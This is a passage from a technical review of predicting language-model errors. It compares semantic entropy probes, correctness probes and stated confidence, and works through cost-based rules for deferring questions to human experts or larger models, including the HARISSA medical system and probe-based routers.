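There is better evidence that grading matters. Kossen and colleagues graded short answers by how many words they shared with the reference answer, which can reject a correct paraphrase. Srey, Wu and colleagues (*From Signals to Transfer*, 2026) trained correctness probes for Qwen-3-8B on three question sets and compared several ways of grading the training answers. Grades from a language model consistently produced better probes than grades based on shared words. If poor grades weakened the correctness probes in 2024, the SEP's advantage should shrink when the grades improve. When Llama-2-70B answered in full sentences, GPT-4 graded the answers, and the SEP's advantage was 2.2 points, compared with 7.9 for short answers. However, the full-sentence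 experiments also used fewer training questions and a different model to compare meanings. For Llama-3-70B, with grades from GPT-4o, the advantage was still 6.2 points. Poor grading probably explains part of the gap but not all of it.

The second explanation is that a correctness probe learns patterns specific to its training questions. If a model does well on geography and badly on sport, for instance, a probe can predict many errors by detecting the topic, but this doesn't help on biomedical questions. Srey and colleagues' results fit this account. Correctness probes on raw hidden states lost much of their advantage over simpler signals when the task changed, and more flexible probes generally transferred worse than linear ones. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also found that a probe fitted on trivia could barely predict errors on mathematical word problems. These results explain why correctness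 probes transfer badly but not why SEPs do better, because neither team trained a SEP.

A SEP can also pick up patterns in the questions, and on BioASQ this may help it. A model that guesses will get about half of yes–no questions right, but few questions that ask for a name. A probe that predicts low entropy for yes–no questions would therefore rank them as safer, often correctly. The SEP's advantage on unseen tasks was particularly large on BioASQ. Repeating the comparison without the yes–no questions would show how much of that advantage comes from them.

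The two kinds of probe also used different layers, because the researchers chose the best layers for each on familiar tasks, but this does not explain the SEP's advantage. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that probes on early and final layers lose much more performance on new kinds of questions than probes on middle layers. For Mistral-7B, the SEP used the last five of 32 layers and the correctness probe used layers 12 to 16, so the layer choice should have favored the correctness probe, yet the SEP outperformed it by 10.5 points. For Llama-2-70B with short answers, the two sets of layers overlapped almost completely, and the SEP outperformed the correctness probe by 7.9 points.

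Weak regularization is harder to rule out. For the figures in the table, the researchers joined the hidden states of five layers, which makes 20,480 numbers per question for Llama-2-7B. They fitted one weight per number on about 2,000 questions, using their software's default penalty. Lee and colleagues later found that a much heavier penalty improved correctness probes. The SEPs had the same number of weights and the same penalty. But a probe with that many weights can also fit the mistakes in its labels, and the word-overlap grades probably contained more mistakes than the entropy labels. A fairer comparison would use language-model grades and tune the penalty separately for each kind of probe.

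### Results on newer models

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, repeated the comparison on familiar tasks with four newer models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families. They used 1,000 questions from each of three sets and tested on 150 of them. One set, MedicalQA, consists of medical exam questions with the answer options removed. The SEP and the correctness probe both read the prefill state. The researchers chose the best layer for each by cross-validation and used a heavier penalty than the default. A language model graded the answers. The table gives AUROCs for predicting errors, averaged over the four models.

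| Signal | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token likelihood of one answer | 0.646 | 0.662 | 0.622 |
| SEP | 0.745 | 0.723 | 0.610 |
| Correctness probe | 0.801 | 0.721 | 0.659 |
| SEP and correctness probe combined | 0.824 | 0.732 | 0.662 |
| Semantic entropy from ten answers | 0.826 | 0.760 | 0.702 |

Semantic entropy from ten answers beat the SEP in all 12 combinations of model and question set, which confirms the earlier finding. The gap was only 0.001 for Gemma on BioASQ, but for Ministral on MedicalQA, semantic entropy scored 0.772 and the SEP scored 0.539, which is close to chance.

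The correctness probe did better here than in the 2024 experiments, possibly in part because of the better grading and heavier penalty. It beat the SEP in nine of the 12 combinations, and the SEP's three wins were all on BioASQ. With 150 test questions, most individual differences are within the margin of error, but the overall pattern favors the correctness probe when a developer has graded answers to the same kind of questions. The experiment cannot show whether SEPs still transfer better to new question sets, because Phillips and colleagues always trained and tested on the same one.

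The combined row comes from a logistic regression on the SEP's score and the correctness probe's score. On TriviaQA, the combination did nearly as well as the method that samples ten answers, though both probes read a single hidden state that the model computes before it answers. Combining the probes gained about 0.01 or less on the other two datasets. The two probes thus seem to capture partly different information, at least on trivia. A developer with graded answers could train both, but would have to sample ten answers for each training question.

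The quality of a SEP also depends on how well semantic entropy works for the questions being asked. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) tested semantic entropy on three models, including GPT-5.2, and found that its benefit over signals that need less compute varied with the dataset and the measure of success. Published scores labeled "SEP" also need checking, because the probe that *OpenHalDet* lists as a SEP is trained on labels of "correct" and "hallucination". That makes it a correctness probe, so its results are not evidence about probes trained on entropy.

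Other researchers have used SEPs as parts of larger detectors. *SEReDeEP* (Wang, 2025) adapts ReDeEP, a detector for systems that retrieve documents before they answer. ReDeEP estimates how far an answer relies on the retrieved text and how far it relies on knowledge stored in the model's weights. SEReDeEP computes both estimates from SEP scores. To estimate reliance on stored knowledge, it applies a SEP to the hidden state before and after a layer's feed-forward block, which seems to hold much of what the model has memorized, and takes the difference. Wang reports accuracy gains of 3% to 10% over ReDeEP. This result supports using SEP scores within a larger detector, but it compares two complete detectors, so it does not measure the SEP's accuracy by itself.

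### Cheaper estimates of semantic entropy

The case for SEPs depends on how much compute sampling takes, and newer methods have reduced it. These methods start from a weakness in the standard formula, which assigns zero probability to any meaning that doesn't appear in a sample of ten answers and so tends to underestimate the entropy. The effect can be large for formal specifications of computer programs, which a model can write in many non-equivalent ways. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) reports that average semantic entropy over 161 programming tasks was 1.00 nat with five samples, 1.97 with 30 and 2.20 with 50. Short factual answers probably have fewer possible meanings, so the error should be smaller for them.

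Ciosek and colleagues correct for unseen meanings with Bayesian statistics. They start with a belief about how probable each meaning is, update it with every sampled answer, and take the average entropy under the updated belief. If there are three possible meanings and, before sampling, every way of dividing the probability among them is equally likely, their formula gives an expected entropy of 0.83 nats after one answer. After ten answers that all agree, it gives 0.47, whereas the standard formula gives 0. Ten identical answers are good evidence of low entropy, but they do not rule out a different eleventh answer. In practice the number of possible meanings is unknown, so the researchers estimate its distribution from a small separate dataset.

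The method also uses the probability that the model gave to each answer it wrote. If the model wrote "Ulm" with a probability of 0.95, then the meaning "born in Ulm" has a probability of at least 0.95, because other wordings can only add to it. If there are three possible meanings, this single answer shows that the entropy is at most 0.23 nats. Ciosek and colleagues say that these probabilities are key to their results. The probabilities also let the system sample only until the estimate is precise enough, so it takes fewer samples on easy questions and more on hard ones.

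*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* reports that its method needs 59% as many samples as the standard one to detect errors equally well, or about six answers instead of ten. The abstract of the journal version gives 53%. *SENECA* (2026) approaches the same problem by using sets of ten answers to estimate the total probability of the meanings that have not yet come up.

Six answers still take far more computation than a SEP, which needs one answer or none. Ciosek and colleagues also find their estimate useful with a single answer, which brings the computation much closer to that of a SEP. The estimate requires token probabilities but no hidden states, so it would work with some models that an operator can reach only through an API. With one answer, though, the estimate varies between questions only with the probability of that answer, so it should rank questions much as sequence likelihood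 does. In experiments by Phillips and colleagues, a related measure, the average likelihood per token, did worse than the SEP on TriviaQA and BioASQ but slightly better on MedicalQA.

Better estimates of semantic entropy could also reduce the sampling needed to train SEPs, and Ciosek and colleagues note that the two approaches are compatible. If six answers per question give labels as good as ten do, 20,000 answers would be enough to label about 3,300 training questions instead of 2,000.

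## From a probe score to a decision to defer

To turn a probe's score into a decision, an operator has to set a threshold, and the best threshold depends on who receives the deferred cases. Suppose that a wrong answer costs one unit, whether it comes from the acting model or from the expert, and that a right answer costs nothing. Each deferral costs $m$, which covers the expert's time and the user's wait, and the expert then errs with probability $r$. If the acting model's answer is right with probability $q$, the expected costs are

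$$\text{deliver: } 1-q, \qquad \text{defer: } m+r$$

The system should therefore defer when $1-q > m+r$, which is the same as $q < 1-m-r$.

If an answer has $q = 0.70$, delivering it has an expected loss of 0.30. With $m = 0.15$, about seven deferrals count as much as one wrong answer. If the expert errs 10% of the time, deferring has an expected loss of 0.25, so the system should defer. If the expert errs 25% of the time, that loss rises to 0.40, so the system should deliver the answer. The probe's score is the same in both cases, but the expert's higher error rate lowers the threshold on $q$ from 0.75 to 0.60.

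The basic idea dates from 1970, when C. K. Chow studied classifiers that can decline to answer. In the usual form, which Mozannar and Sontag (2020) describe in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, declining has a constant penalty $c$ and the classifier answers only when it is at least $1-c$ confident. In the rule above, $c = m + r$. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) generalizes this penalty slightly by weighting the expert's errors, for cases where an expert's mistake does more or less harm than a model's.

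The rule also covers systems that withhold an answer without passing the question to anyone. Then $r$ drops out, and $m$ is the loss from leaving the user without an answer. In *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence*, Huang, Datla and colleagues (2025) built such a system for customer support at a financial company, where they considered a wrong answer worse than none. They estimated confidence from the acting model's internal activations and found that one layer of an 8-billion-parameter model was enough to preserve accuracy.

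An operator can use the threshold $1-m-r$ directly only if the probe is well calibrated on the questions users ask. Otherwise the operator has to choose a threshold using graded answers, and may have to choose again if the questions or the model change. Often the main constraint is the expert's time. If a clinic can review 10% of questions, the system can defer the 10% with the lowest scores. Each limit on the deferral rate corresponds to some value of the deferral cost $c$. If the limit puts the threshold at 0.55, the clinic is acting as if $c$ were 0.45. The rule treats every case as a single decision, so it does not cover agents that decide repeatedly within one task.

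### Errors and the benefit of deferral

A correctness probe estimates $q$, but the decision also depends on $r$, which can differ from question to question. The table gives an invented example with $m = 0.15$.

| | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the model is right ($q$) | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Probability that the expert is wrong ($r$) | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Expected cost of delivering | 0.60 | 0.30 |
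| Expected cost of deferring | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Better choice | deliver | defer |

The model is more likely to be wrong on question A than on question B, but the expert would probably be wrong on A too. Deferring B to the expert would prevent many more errors. Even if the probe estimates $q$ perfectly, no threshold on $q$ can defer B while letting the model answer A.

Research on learning to defer addresses this by using data on the expert's answers as well as the model's. Mozannar and Sontag train a classifier with one additional output that means "defer". Let $s_y$ be the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label $y$, and $s_\perp$ the probability it assigns to deferral. The loss on one training example is

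$$L = -\log s_y - \mathbf{1}[\text{expert right}]\,\log s_\perp$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If the expert was wrong, only the first term remains and the classifier learns the correct label as usual. If the expert was right, the classifier is also rewarded for deferring. Suppose the most likely label is right with probability 0.70 and the expert with probability 0.90. The outputs that minimize the expected loss are $0.70/1.90 = 0.37$ for that label and $0.90/1.90 = 0.47$ for deferral, so the system defers. In general it defers when the expert is more likely to be right. This version sets $m$ to zero, though the method can include a cost for each deferral.

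A simpler method estimates separately how likely the model and the expert are to be right, and compares the two. This suits a probe because it leaves the acting model unchanged. Mozannar and Sontag object that a classifier of limited capacity can do better by concentrating on the cases where the expert is weak, which it can do only if it trains together with the deferral rule. An operator who cannot retrain the acting model cannot get this improvement anyway.

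Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, worked out when the model's confidence is enough. They studied cascades, in which a small model answers first and can pass the case to a larger one. The best rule defers when the larger model's probability of being right exceeds the smaller model's by more than the cost of running it:

$$(1-r) - q > m$$

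A threshold on $q$ alone does as well as the cost rule if ranking cases by $q$ gives the same order as ranking them by the small model's advantage over the expert, $q-(1-r)$. The simplest case is an expert who is equally reliable on every question, because $r$ is then constant. The condition also holds for an expert who does worse on hard questions, as long as the expert's advantage over the small model keeps growing as $q$ falls.

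Jitkrittum and colleagues tested the theory on image classifiers. In one experiment, they trained the larger model on every dog image and a varying share of the other images. When it had seen all the other images, using its confidence as well as the small model's barely improved on using the small model's confidence alone. When it had seen only 4% or 2% of them, deferring based on the small model's confidence alone sent the larger model many images it could not classify, and using both models' confidence gave much better accuracy at the same deferral rate. The small model's confidence alone also did worse when some classes had random labels, because the system deferred images that neither model could get right. A medical question with too little information for any diagnosis would cause the same problem.

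The comparison in the dog experiment required running the larger model on every image, which defeats the purpose of a cascade. Jitkrittum and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict the benefit from the first model's output probabilities. One version used the training label

$$z = \mathbf{1}[\text{second model right}] - \mathbf{1}[\text{first model right}]$$

which is 1 if deferral would correct an error, −1 if it would introduce one, and 0 if it would make no difference. The system defers when the predicted $z$ exceeds the cost. This improved on confidence alone in the settings where confidence had failed. But when the second model had seen 8% of the other images, its advantage was harder to predict, and the network overfitted badly although its hidden layers had only 64 and 16 units.

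A probe could learn the same label from hidden states. Moslem and Kelleher describe a machine-translation system, RouteLMT, that does something similar. It uses a small translator's prompt states to predict how much a larger model would improve the translation, rather than how hard the sentence is.

When the expert is a person, labels of this kind are expensive because the person has to answer the training questions. The person may also have information that is not in the text, as when a clinician can examine the patient, so $r$ may be lower than the question suggests. If there are few expert answers, a constant $r$ is a reasonable start, but the operator should measure it on cases the system would defer, because these are hard for the model and the expert's error rate on them may be higher than average.

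### HARISSA, a complete system

HARISSA, the medical question-answering system from the opening example, decides both whether to defer and how much computation to spend on a question. Alkiek and colleagues tested it in two settings. On a device, one 4-billion-parameter Qwen model can answer directly or reason first. Reasoning first takes about eight times as long on MedQA. On a server, four Qwen models with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters can each answer directly. The questions came from MedQA, MedMCQA and the multiple-choice parts of BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of reasoning problems.

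The system aims to minimize

$$\mathcal{R} = \mathbb{E}[e] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[T] + \mu\,\mathbb{E}[d]$$

where $e$ is 1 if the system delivers a wrong answer, $T$ is the time it takes in seconds, and $d$ is 1 if it defers. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are the costs of one second and one deferral, measured in wrong answers. The objective has no separate term for the expert's mistakes, so $\mu$ has to include them and corresponds to $m+r$ in the cost rule. It is also the same for every question, which means the system predicts errors and not the benefit of deferral.

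On the device, Alkiek and colleagues treated one percentage point of accuracy as worth ten seconds, so $\lambda = 0.001$. With deferral switched off on MedQA, always answering directly gives $0.212 + 0.0098 = 0.222$, and always reasoning gives $0.138 + 0.081 = 0.219$. HARISSA gives $0.143 + 0.033 = 0.176$, because it is nearly as accurate as always reasoning but reasons on only 29% of questions.

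To prepare the system, the researchers run every way of answering on every training question and grade the results. They fine-tune each model with LoRA adapters so that its hidden states predict these grades. For each way of answering, they then fit two logistic-regression probes, a prefill probe on the prefill state and an answer probe on the answer state. They calibrate both probes with isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to held-out data.

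The system then handles a question as follows:

1. It takes the ways of answering in order, cheapest first. For each one except the last, it skips ahead without generating if the prefill probe's score is below the skip threshold.
2. If it does not skip, it generates an answer. It keeps the answer and stops if the answer probe's score reaches the fall-through threshold. Otherwise it discards the answer and tries the next way.
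3. If it reaches the last way of answering, it generates that answer and stops.
4. It delivers the answer it stopped with if the answer probe's score reaches the deferral threshold, and otherwise defers the question to a person.

Suppose the skip threshold on the server is 0.60 and the other two thresholds are 0.50. The prefill probe gives the 2-billion-parameter model 0.40, so the system skips it. The probe gives the 4-billion-parameter model 0.70, so that model writes an answer, but the answer probe scores the answer 0.45 and the system discards it. The next model gets 0.72 from the prefill probe and its answer scores 0.80, so the system delivers that answer.

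The cost rule would set the deferral threshold at $1-\mu$. Alkiek and colleagues instead set it equal to the fall-through threshold, which they had chosen with deferral switched off. The system can therefore defer only answers from the last way of answering, because it accepts an earlier answer only if that answer passes the same threshold. On the server, no MedQA or MedMCQA question reached the largest model, so the system deferred nothing at this setting, although 18.2% of its MedQA answers and 39.8% of its MedMCQA answers were wrong. A deployment that needs a particular error rate should set the deferral threshold separately.

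### How well HARISSA defers

On the device, the answer probe had an AUROC of 0.83 on MedQA, averaged over direct and reasoned answers, compared with 0.63 for the prefill probe. The gap was smaller on BBH, where the AUROCs were 0.92 and 0.81. Skipping wasn't worthwhile on the medical questions because the prefill probe was too weak and a direct answer was quick compared with reasoning. The best skip threshold on the device was 0 for all three datasets, so the prefill probe had no effect there. It was more useful on the server, where removing it lowered MedQA accuracy from 81.8% to 75.5% and made the system slightly slower.

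Alkiek and colleagues compared deferral signals by using each one to rank the answers HARISSA would deliver, then deferring the lowest-ranked 10%. On the device, 11.3% of BBH answers were wrong before deferral. The table shows how many wrong answers remained.

| Signal | Wrong answers delivered (% of all questions) | Share of deferred answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probe | 4.9 | 64% |
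| Sequence likelihood | 7.6 | 37% |
| Self-REF confidence token | 7.9 | 34% |

The last column follows from the others. Deferring 10% of the questions by the answer probe's ranking prevented wrong answers on 6.4% of all questions. The choice of signal can decide whether deferral is worthwhile. If $m+r$ is 0.5, deferring 10% of questions is as bad as giving wrong answers on 5% of them. Deferral is then worthwhile with the answer probe, but with either of the other signals the system would do better to deliver every answer.

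The answer probe left the fewest wrong answers in five of the six combinations of dataset and setting. The exception was MedMCQA on the server, where it was about one percentage point behind sequence likelihood and logit margin. One possible reason is that HARISSA has already used the answer probe to choose which answers to keep. The remaining answers all have fairly high probe scores, so the probe may separate them less well than a signal the system has not yet used. But this applies to the other combinations too, and a one-point difference may be chance. For MedQA on the device, for example, the skip threshold was 0, so the version without the skip step should match the full system, but its reported accuracy is 0.9 points higher.

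All of these results come from fine-tuned models. For comparison, Alkiek and colleagues also fitted probes to the frozen model. The answer probe on the device had the following AUROCs.

| Dataset and way of answering | Frozen model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA, direct | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| MedQA, reasoning | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| MedMCQA, direct | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| MedMCQA, reasoning | 0.72 | 0.75 |
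| BBH, direct | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| BBH, reasoning | 0.85 | 0.93 |

Fine-tuning helped most with direct answers. After the model had reasoned about a MedQA question, the frozen model's probe was almost as good as the fine-tuned one's. When the systems answered every question on the device, the frozen system was less accurate than the fine-tuned one by 2.5 points on MedQA, 5.5 on MedMCQA and 2.6 on BBH. On the server, it was less accurate by 1.3 points on MedQA and 1.7 on BBH, but 7 points more accurate on MedMCQA, where it took 1.7 times as long. These comparisons involve no deferral, so they do not show whether a frozen model's probe would keep the advantage over sequence likelihood and Self-REF.

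The main tests also use new questions from the same datasets the probes were trained on. A hospital's own questions would differ from exam questions in format and subject, and probes often do worse after such a change. The researchers repeated the device experiment with two other models, Gemma 4 and Cogito, training and testing on the same three datasets. The answer probe's AUROC on MedQA was 0.77 for Gemma and 0.73 for Cogito, so the strength of the signal depends partly on the model.

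### Routing to a larger model

When a system defers to another language model, researchers can run that model on every test question and measure the benefit directly. *Confident or Seek Stronger* did this with eight small models, two larger ones and 14 datasets, comparing eight signals for deciding which questions to pass to the larger models. The best three were a probe trained on the same dataset as the test questions, a probe trained on the other 13 datasets, and perplexity, which measures how improbable the answer was under the small model. Both probes were four-layer neural networks. Asking the small models to state their confidence in words worked poorly.

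The experiments also show where passing a question to the larger model gains little. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the researchers kept the 20% of questions on which a 4-billion-parameter model was most confident. Its accuracy on these nearly equalled that of the larger model, GPT-4o mini. On this test, low confidence predicted both the smaller model's errors and the benefit of deferring fairly well, as expected from the theory when the larger model has no narrow specialty.

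For a given small model and signal, the scores had nearly the same distribution on all 14 datasets. The researchers used this to set thresholds for a new dataset without any of its questions. They sampled scores from the other 13 datasets and chose the threshold that would defer the desired share of the sampled questions. They tried this with two signals, perplexity and the probe trained on other datasets. For both, the curves of accuracy against deferral rate closely matched those from thresholds set on the new dataset itself.

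This method can control the deferral rate but not the error rate. If a model answers 90% of one dataset correctly and 60% of another, calibrated scores have to average 0.90 on the first and 0.60 on the second, so scores with the same distribution on both cannot be calibrated on both. An operator who wants to limit errors still needs some graded answers from the new task.

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, fitted a prefill probe to every candidate model instead of only the small one. The candidates were two 7-billion-parameter models and GPT-OSS-20B with low, medium or high reasoning effort. Each answered a problem five times and gave its most common answer. The router chooses the candidate $i$ with the highest value of

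$$p_i - \lambda c_i$$

where $p_i$ is its probe's estimate of success and $c_i$ is its average cost, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. With two candidates, the router chooses the more expensive one when its advantage in $p$ exceeds $\lambda$ times the difference in cost. This is the rule of Jitkrittum and colleagues, with a probe estimating each probability, so the router predicts the benefit and not just the small model's error. It has to process the prompt with every candidate, but only the chosen one generates answers.

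On MATH, a set of competition problems, the router matched the accuracy of high reasoning effort at about 70% lower cost:

| Strategy | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| High reasoning effort on every problem | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| Medium reasoning effort on every problem | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| Probe router | 92.1% | $12.56 |
| Perfect choice for each problem | 95.7% | $6.44 |

Most of this saving does not require a probe. An operator who used medium effort throughout would pay slightly less than with the router and lose 0.7 points of accuracy. On GSM8K, one of the 7-billion-parameter models alone reached 94.5% for $0.43, while the router cost $0.47 for the same accuracy. The router did better on AIME 2025, a harder competition. It matched the 93.3% accuracy of high effort at 37% lower cost, while medium effort reached only 83.3%. But that test has 30 problems, so the gap is three problems. The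 router's results also come from trying many values of $\lambda$, whereas an operator has to choose one in advance.

Lugoloobi and colleagues report that prefill probes get worse as the model reasons more. For GPT-OSS-20B, the average AUROC over three mathematics datasets fell from 0.78 with low effort to 0.64 with high effort. Much of this fall comes from AIME, where the model with high effort got only two of 30 problems wrong, too few to measure an AUROC reliably. On MATH, with 5,000 test problems, the AUROC was 0.85 with low effort and 0.86 with high effort. On 2,975 problems from the AMC, another school competition, it fell from 0.79 to 0.69. The decline therefore seems real on some problems, but it does not occur on all of them.

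The AMC problems also have difficulty ratings based on students' results. A linear probe on prefill states predicted these ratings with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, compared with 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own success rate. Hidden states might therefore help estimate $r$ as well as $q$ when a system defers to a person. However, a method based only on the words in the problem reached 0.72 to 0.74, and the problems students find difficult may not be the ones an expert does.

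### Comparing scores from different models' probes

A router that compares scores from different models' probes needs those scores to be on the same scale. Raw scores are not, since a score of 2 might be exceptional for one model's probe and ordinary for another's. Calibration converts the scores to probabilities, which share a scale, but a router can still choose the wrong model even when every probe is perfectly calibrated.

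Suppose half of all questions are easy and half are hard. The small model gets 95% of the easy ones right and 60% of the hard ones. The large model gets 99% and 77%, which averages 88%. The small model's probe distinguishes the two kinds perfectly and scores them 0.95 and 0.60. The large model's probe cannot distinguish them and scores every question 0.88. Both probes are calibrated. A router that picks the higher score sends the hard questions to the large model and the easy ones to the small model, although the large model would do better on both. Its overall accuracy is 86%, lower than the 88% from using the large model for everything.

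A calibrated score is only an average over all questions that get the same score from that probe. Even when the small model's probe shows that a question is easy, the router does not use this to revise its estimate for the large model.

Alkiek and colleagues tested such a comparison on the server. They had all four models answer every question, scored each answer with that model's own probe, and returned the highest-scoring answer. On MedQA this gave 89.7% accuracy, compared with 88.4% for the largest model alone, and took about twice as long. Choosing a correct answer whenever any model gave one would have reached 95.3%. On MedMCQA, accuracy was 1.1 points lower than the largest model's. Lugoloobi and colleagues found a similarly small gain on MATH when they ignored cost and chose the candidate with the highest estimate. Accuracy was 93.1%, compared with 92.0% for the best single candidate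 and 95.7% for a perfect choice.

A developer could instead train one classifier on all the probes' scores, using labels that show which models got each question right. In the invented example, the classifier would learn that the large model is 99% accurate when the small model's probe gives 0.95. It would then send every question to the large model unless the small model's lower cost justified the extra errors.

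## Probes compared with the model's own stated confidence

Asking a model how sure it is takes far less setup than training a probe, so a probe is worthwhile only if it predicts errors better than the model's stated confidence. *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (2024) compared probes with stated confidence, P(True) and sequence likelihood. The probe usually does better in newer experiments, but in many of them it is trained on graded answers while the model is only prompted.

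### How self-report becomes a deferral score

The simplest way to get a model's stated confidence is to prompt it for a percentage. The system divides this by 100 and defers if the result is below a threshold. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) compared this prompt with two others on five Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The second prompt offered five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", each mapped to a fixed probability. The third let the model answer or pass, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. A model that is right with probability $q$ scores $q - 2(1-q)$ points on average by answering. This is positive only if $q > 2/3$, so passing is equivalent to deferring with a threshold of 0.67.

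The three prompts gave inconsistent results. Of 15,000 percentages, 13,121 were 90 or higher, yet the model passed in 26.8% of those cases when given the option. The rank correlation was 0.13 between percentages and labels, 0.25 between labels and passes, and −0.07 between percentages and passes. The bunching of percentages near 100 explains part of this, because tied scores limit how strong a correlation can be. Ties also mean that a system meant to defer the lowest-scoring 10% of answers cannot choose among hundreds with the same score.

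A probe's advantage over self-reported confidence can depend on which prompt the researchers used. *MetaFaith* (2025) found that asking models to express uncertainty made their wording better match their actual confidence, but the best prompt varied by model. *DirEAG* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the stated confidence of models trained on human feedback can be better calibrated than their token probabilities, although overconfidence is common.

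P(True) gives finer scores. In the version that Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, uses, the model judges its answer by choosing between A (true) and B (false). If $z_A$ and $z_B$ are the scores it gives to the two letters, then

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{e^{z_A}}{e^{z_A}+e^{z_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_A-z_B)}}$$

With scores of 2.0 for A and 0.5 for B, P(True) is 0.82. In a standard language model, each letter's score is the dot product of a fixed weight vector with the final, normalized hidden state $h$. The difference between the scores is therefore $(u_A-u_B)\cdot h$, where $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the weight vectors for the two letters. This has the same form as a linear probe, except that the weights come from the model's general training. A probe on the same hidden state with $w = u_A - u_B$ would reproduce P(True) exactly. Training the probe on graded answers can find better weights, which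 gives it an advantage over an untrained P(True).

Self-REF reduces this disadvantage through fine-tuning and uses the probability of its confidence token as the score. HARISSA's answer probe still left fewer wrong answers than Self-REF in most tests. The ten-sample version of P(True), however, beat semantic entropy probes.

### Ranking and calibration in forecasts

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, compared probes with stated confidence on questions about news events. Their main model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which had been fine-tuned for forecasting, wrote its reasoning, an answer and a probability that the answer was right. The researchers told it in the prompt that the Brier score would determine its reward. They trained a probe that summarizes layer 21's hidden states across the prompt and the reasoning, and tested it on ten answers to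 each of 302 questions.

They measured calibration with expected calibration error (ECE). This sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\rvert$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $N$ is the total, and $\text{acc}_b$ and $\text{conf}_b$ are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. If a model states a confidence of 0.9 for 80 answers and gets 75% of them right, and states 0.5 for 20 answers and gets 50% of them right, its ECE is $0.8 \times 0.15 = 0.12$. The table includes two general-purpose models that the team tested on the same kind of question.

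| Model | Probe AUROC | Stated AUROC | Probe ECE | Stated ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

For the forecasting model, the probe improves on stated confidence only in calibration. Answers with a stated confidence of 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those at 0.75 were right 44% of the time. If deferring is a quarter as bad as giving a wrong answer, the system should deliver only answers that are at least 75% likely to be right. A system that relied on stated confidence would wrongly deliver the answers at 0.93. An operator with graded answers could correct for this by learning that 0.93 means about 0.70. Stated confidence already ranked the answers as well as the probe did, so a system that defers a fixed share of cases would gain little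 from this probe.

The probe ranked answers better than stated confidence did for the two GLM models, but some of that lead may arise because the probe's input included the model's reasoning, which sometimes contained a draft answer or a stated probability. After the researchers removed such cases, the lead in AUROC was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air (95% confidence interval 0.069 to 0.149) and 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash (−0.006 to 0.111), so the lead for GLM-4.7-Flash could be zero. The stated confidence of the model fine-tuned for forecasting ranked answers better than that of either GLM model, which suggests that such training helps, though the models also differ in other ways.

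Probes on the forecasting model reached an AUROC of about 0.76 at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning. Stated confidence may also be available early. When Sarfati and colleagues forced a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family to answer immediately, its stated confidence had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the confidence it stated after reasoning.

### Before and after the answer

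Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, tested probes and stated confidence before and after the model answered. Five open models estimated their chance of solving a problem before attempting it, then answered, then estimated the probability that their answer was right. The probes read hidden states at the last token of each confidence prompt, just before the model generated its number. Both signals therefore come from the same point in the model's computation, which makes this a good test of whether the hidden states contain information that isn't reflected in the stated number.

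The table shows the AUROC of stated confidence, averaged over the five models, and how much higher the best probe scored.

| Questions | Stated, before answering | Probe's lead | Stated, after answering | Probe's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| Logic | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| Mathematics | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.07 |

The probes also had a lower ECE, by 0.17 to 0.20 on factual and logic questions and by 0.01 to 0.06 on mathematics. This part of the comparison is less fair because Kale selected the questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of the data. A probe trained on such data learns roughly what share of answers is right, while the acting model does not have this information. The selection should not affect AUROC much, so the ranking results are better evidence.

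Even there, the probes had about 1,000 graded answers to learn from and the models had none. The models were also fairly small. Kale also asked two larger commercial models for their confidence after they had answered mathematics questions, and the AUROC was 0.75 for GPT-5.4 and 0.79 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model makes different errors, so these figures do not show that either model's stated confidence would match a probe on its own hidden states, which are not public. They do suggest that a small model's stated confidence is an easy baseline for a probe to beat. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also found that a 70-billion-parameter model's stated confidence outperformed their probe on simple arithmetic.

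Waiting for the answer improves both signals on average but takes 2.2 to 2.5 times as much computation. Kale therefore trained a third predictor to estimate, from the hidden state before the answer, the score that the later probe would give. It minimizes

$$\sum_i (\hat c_i - t_i)^2$$

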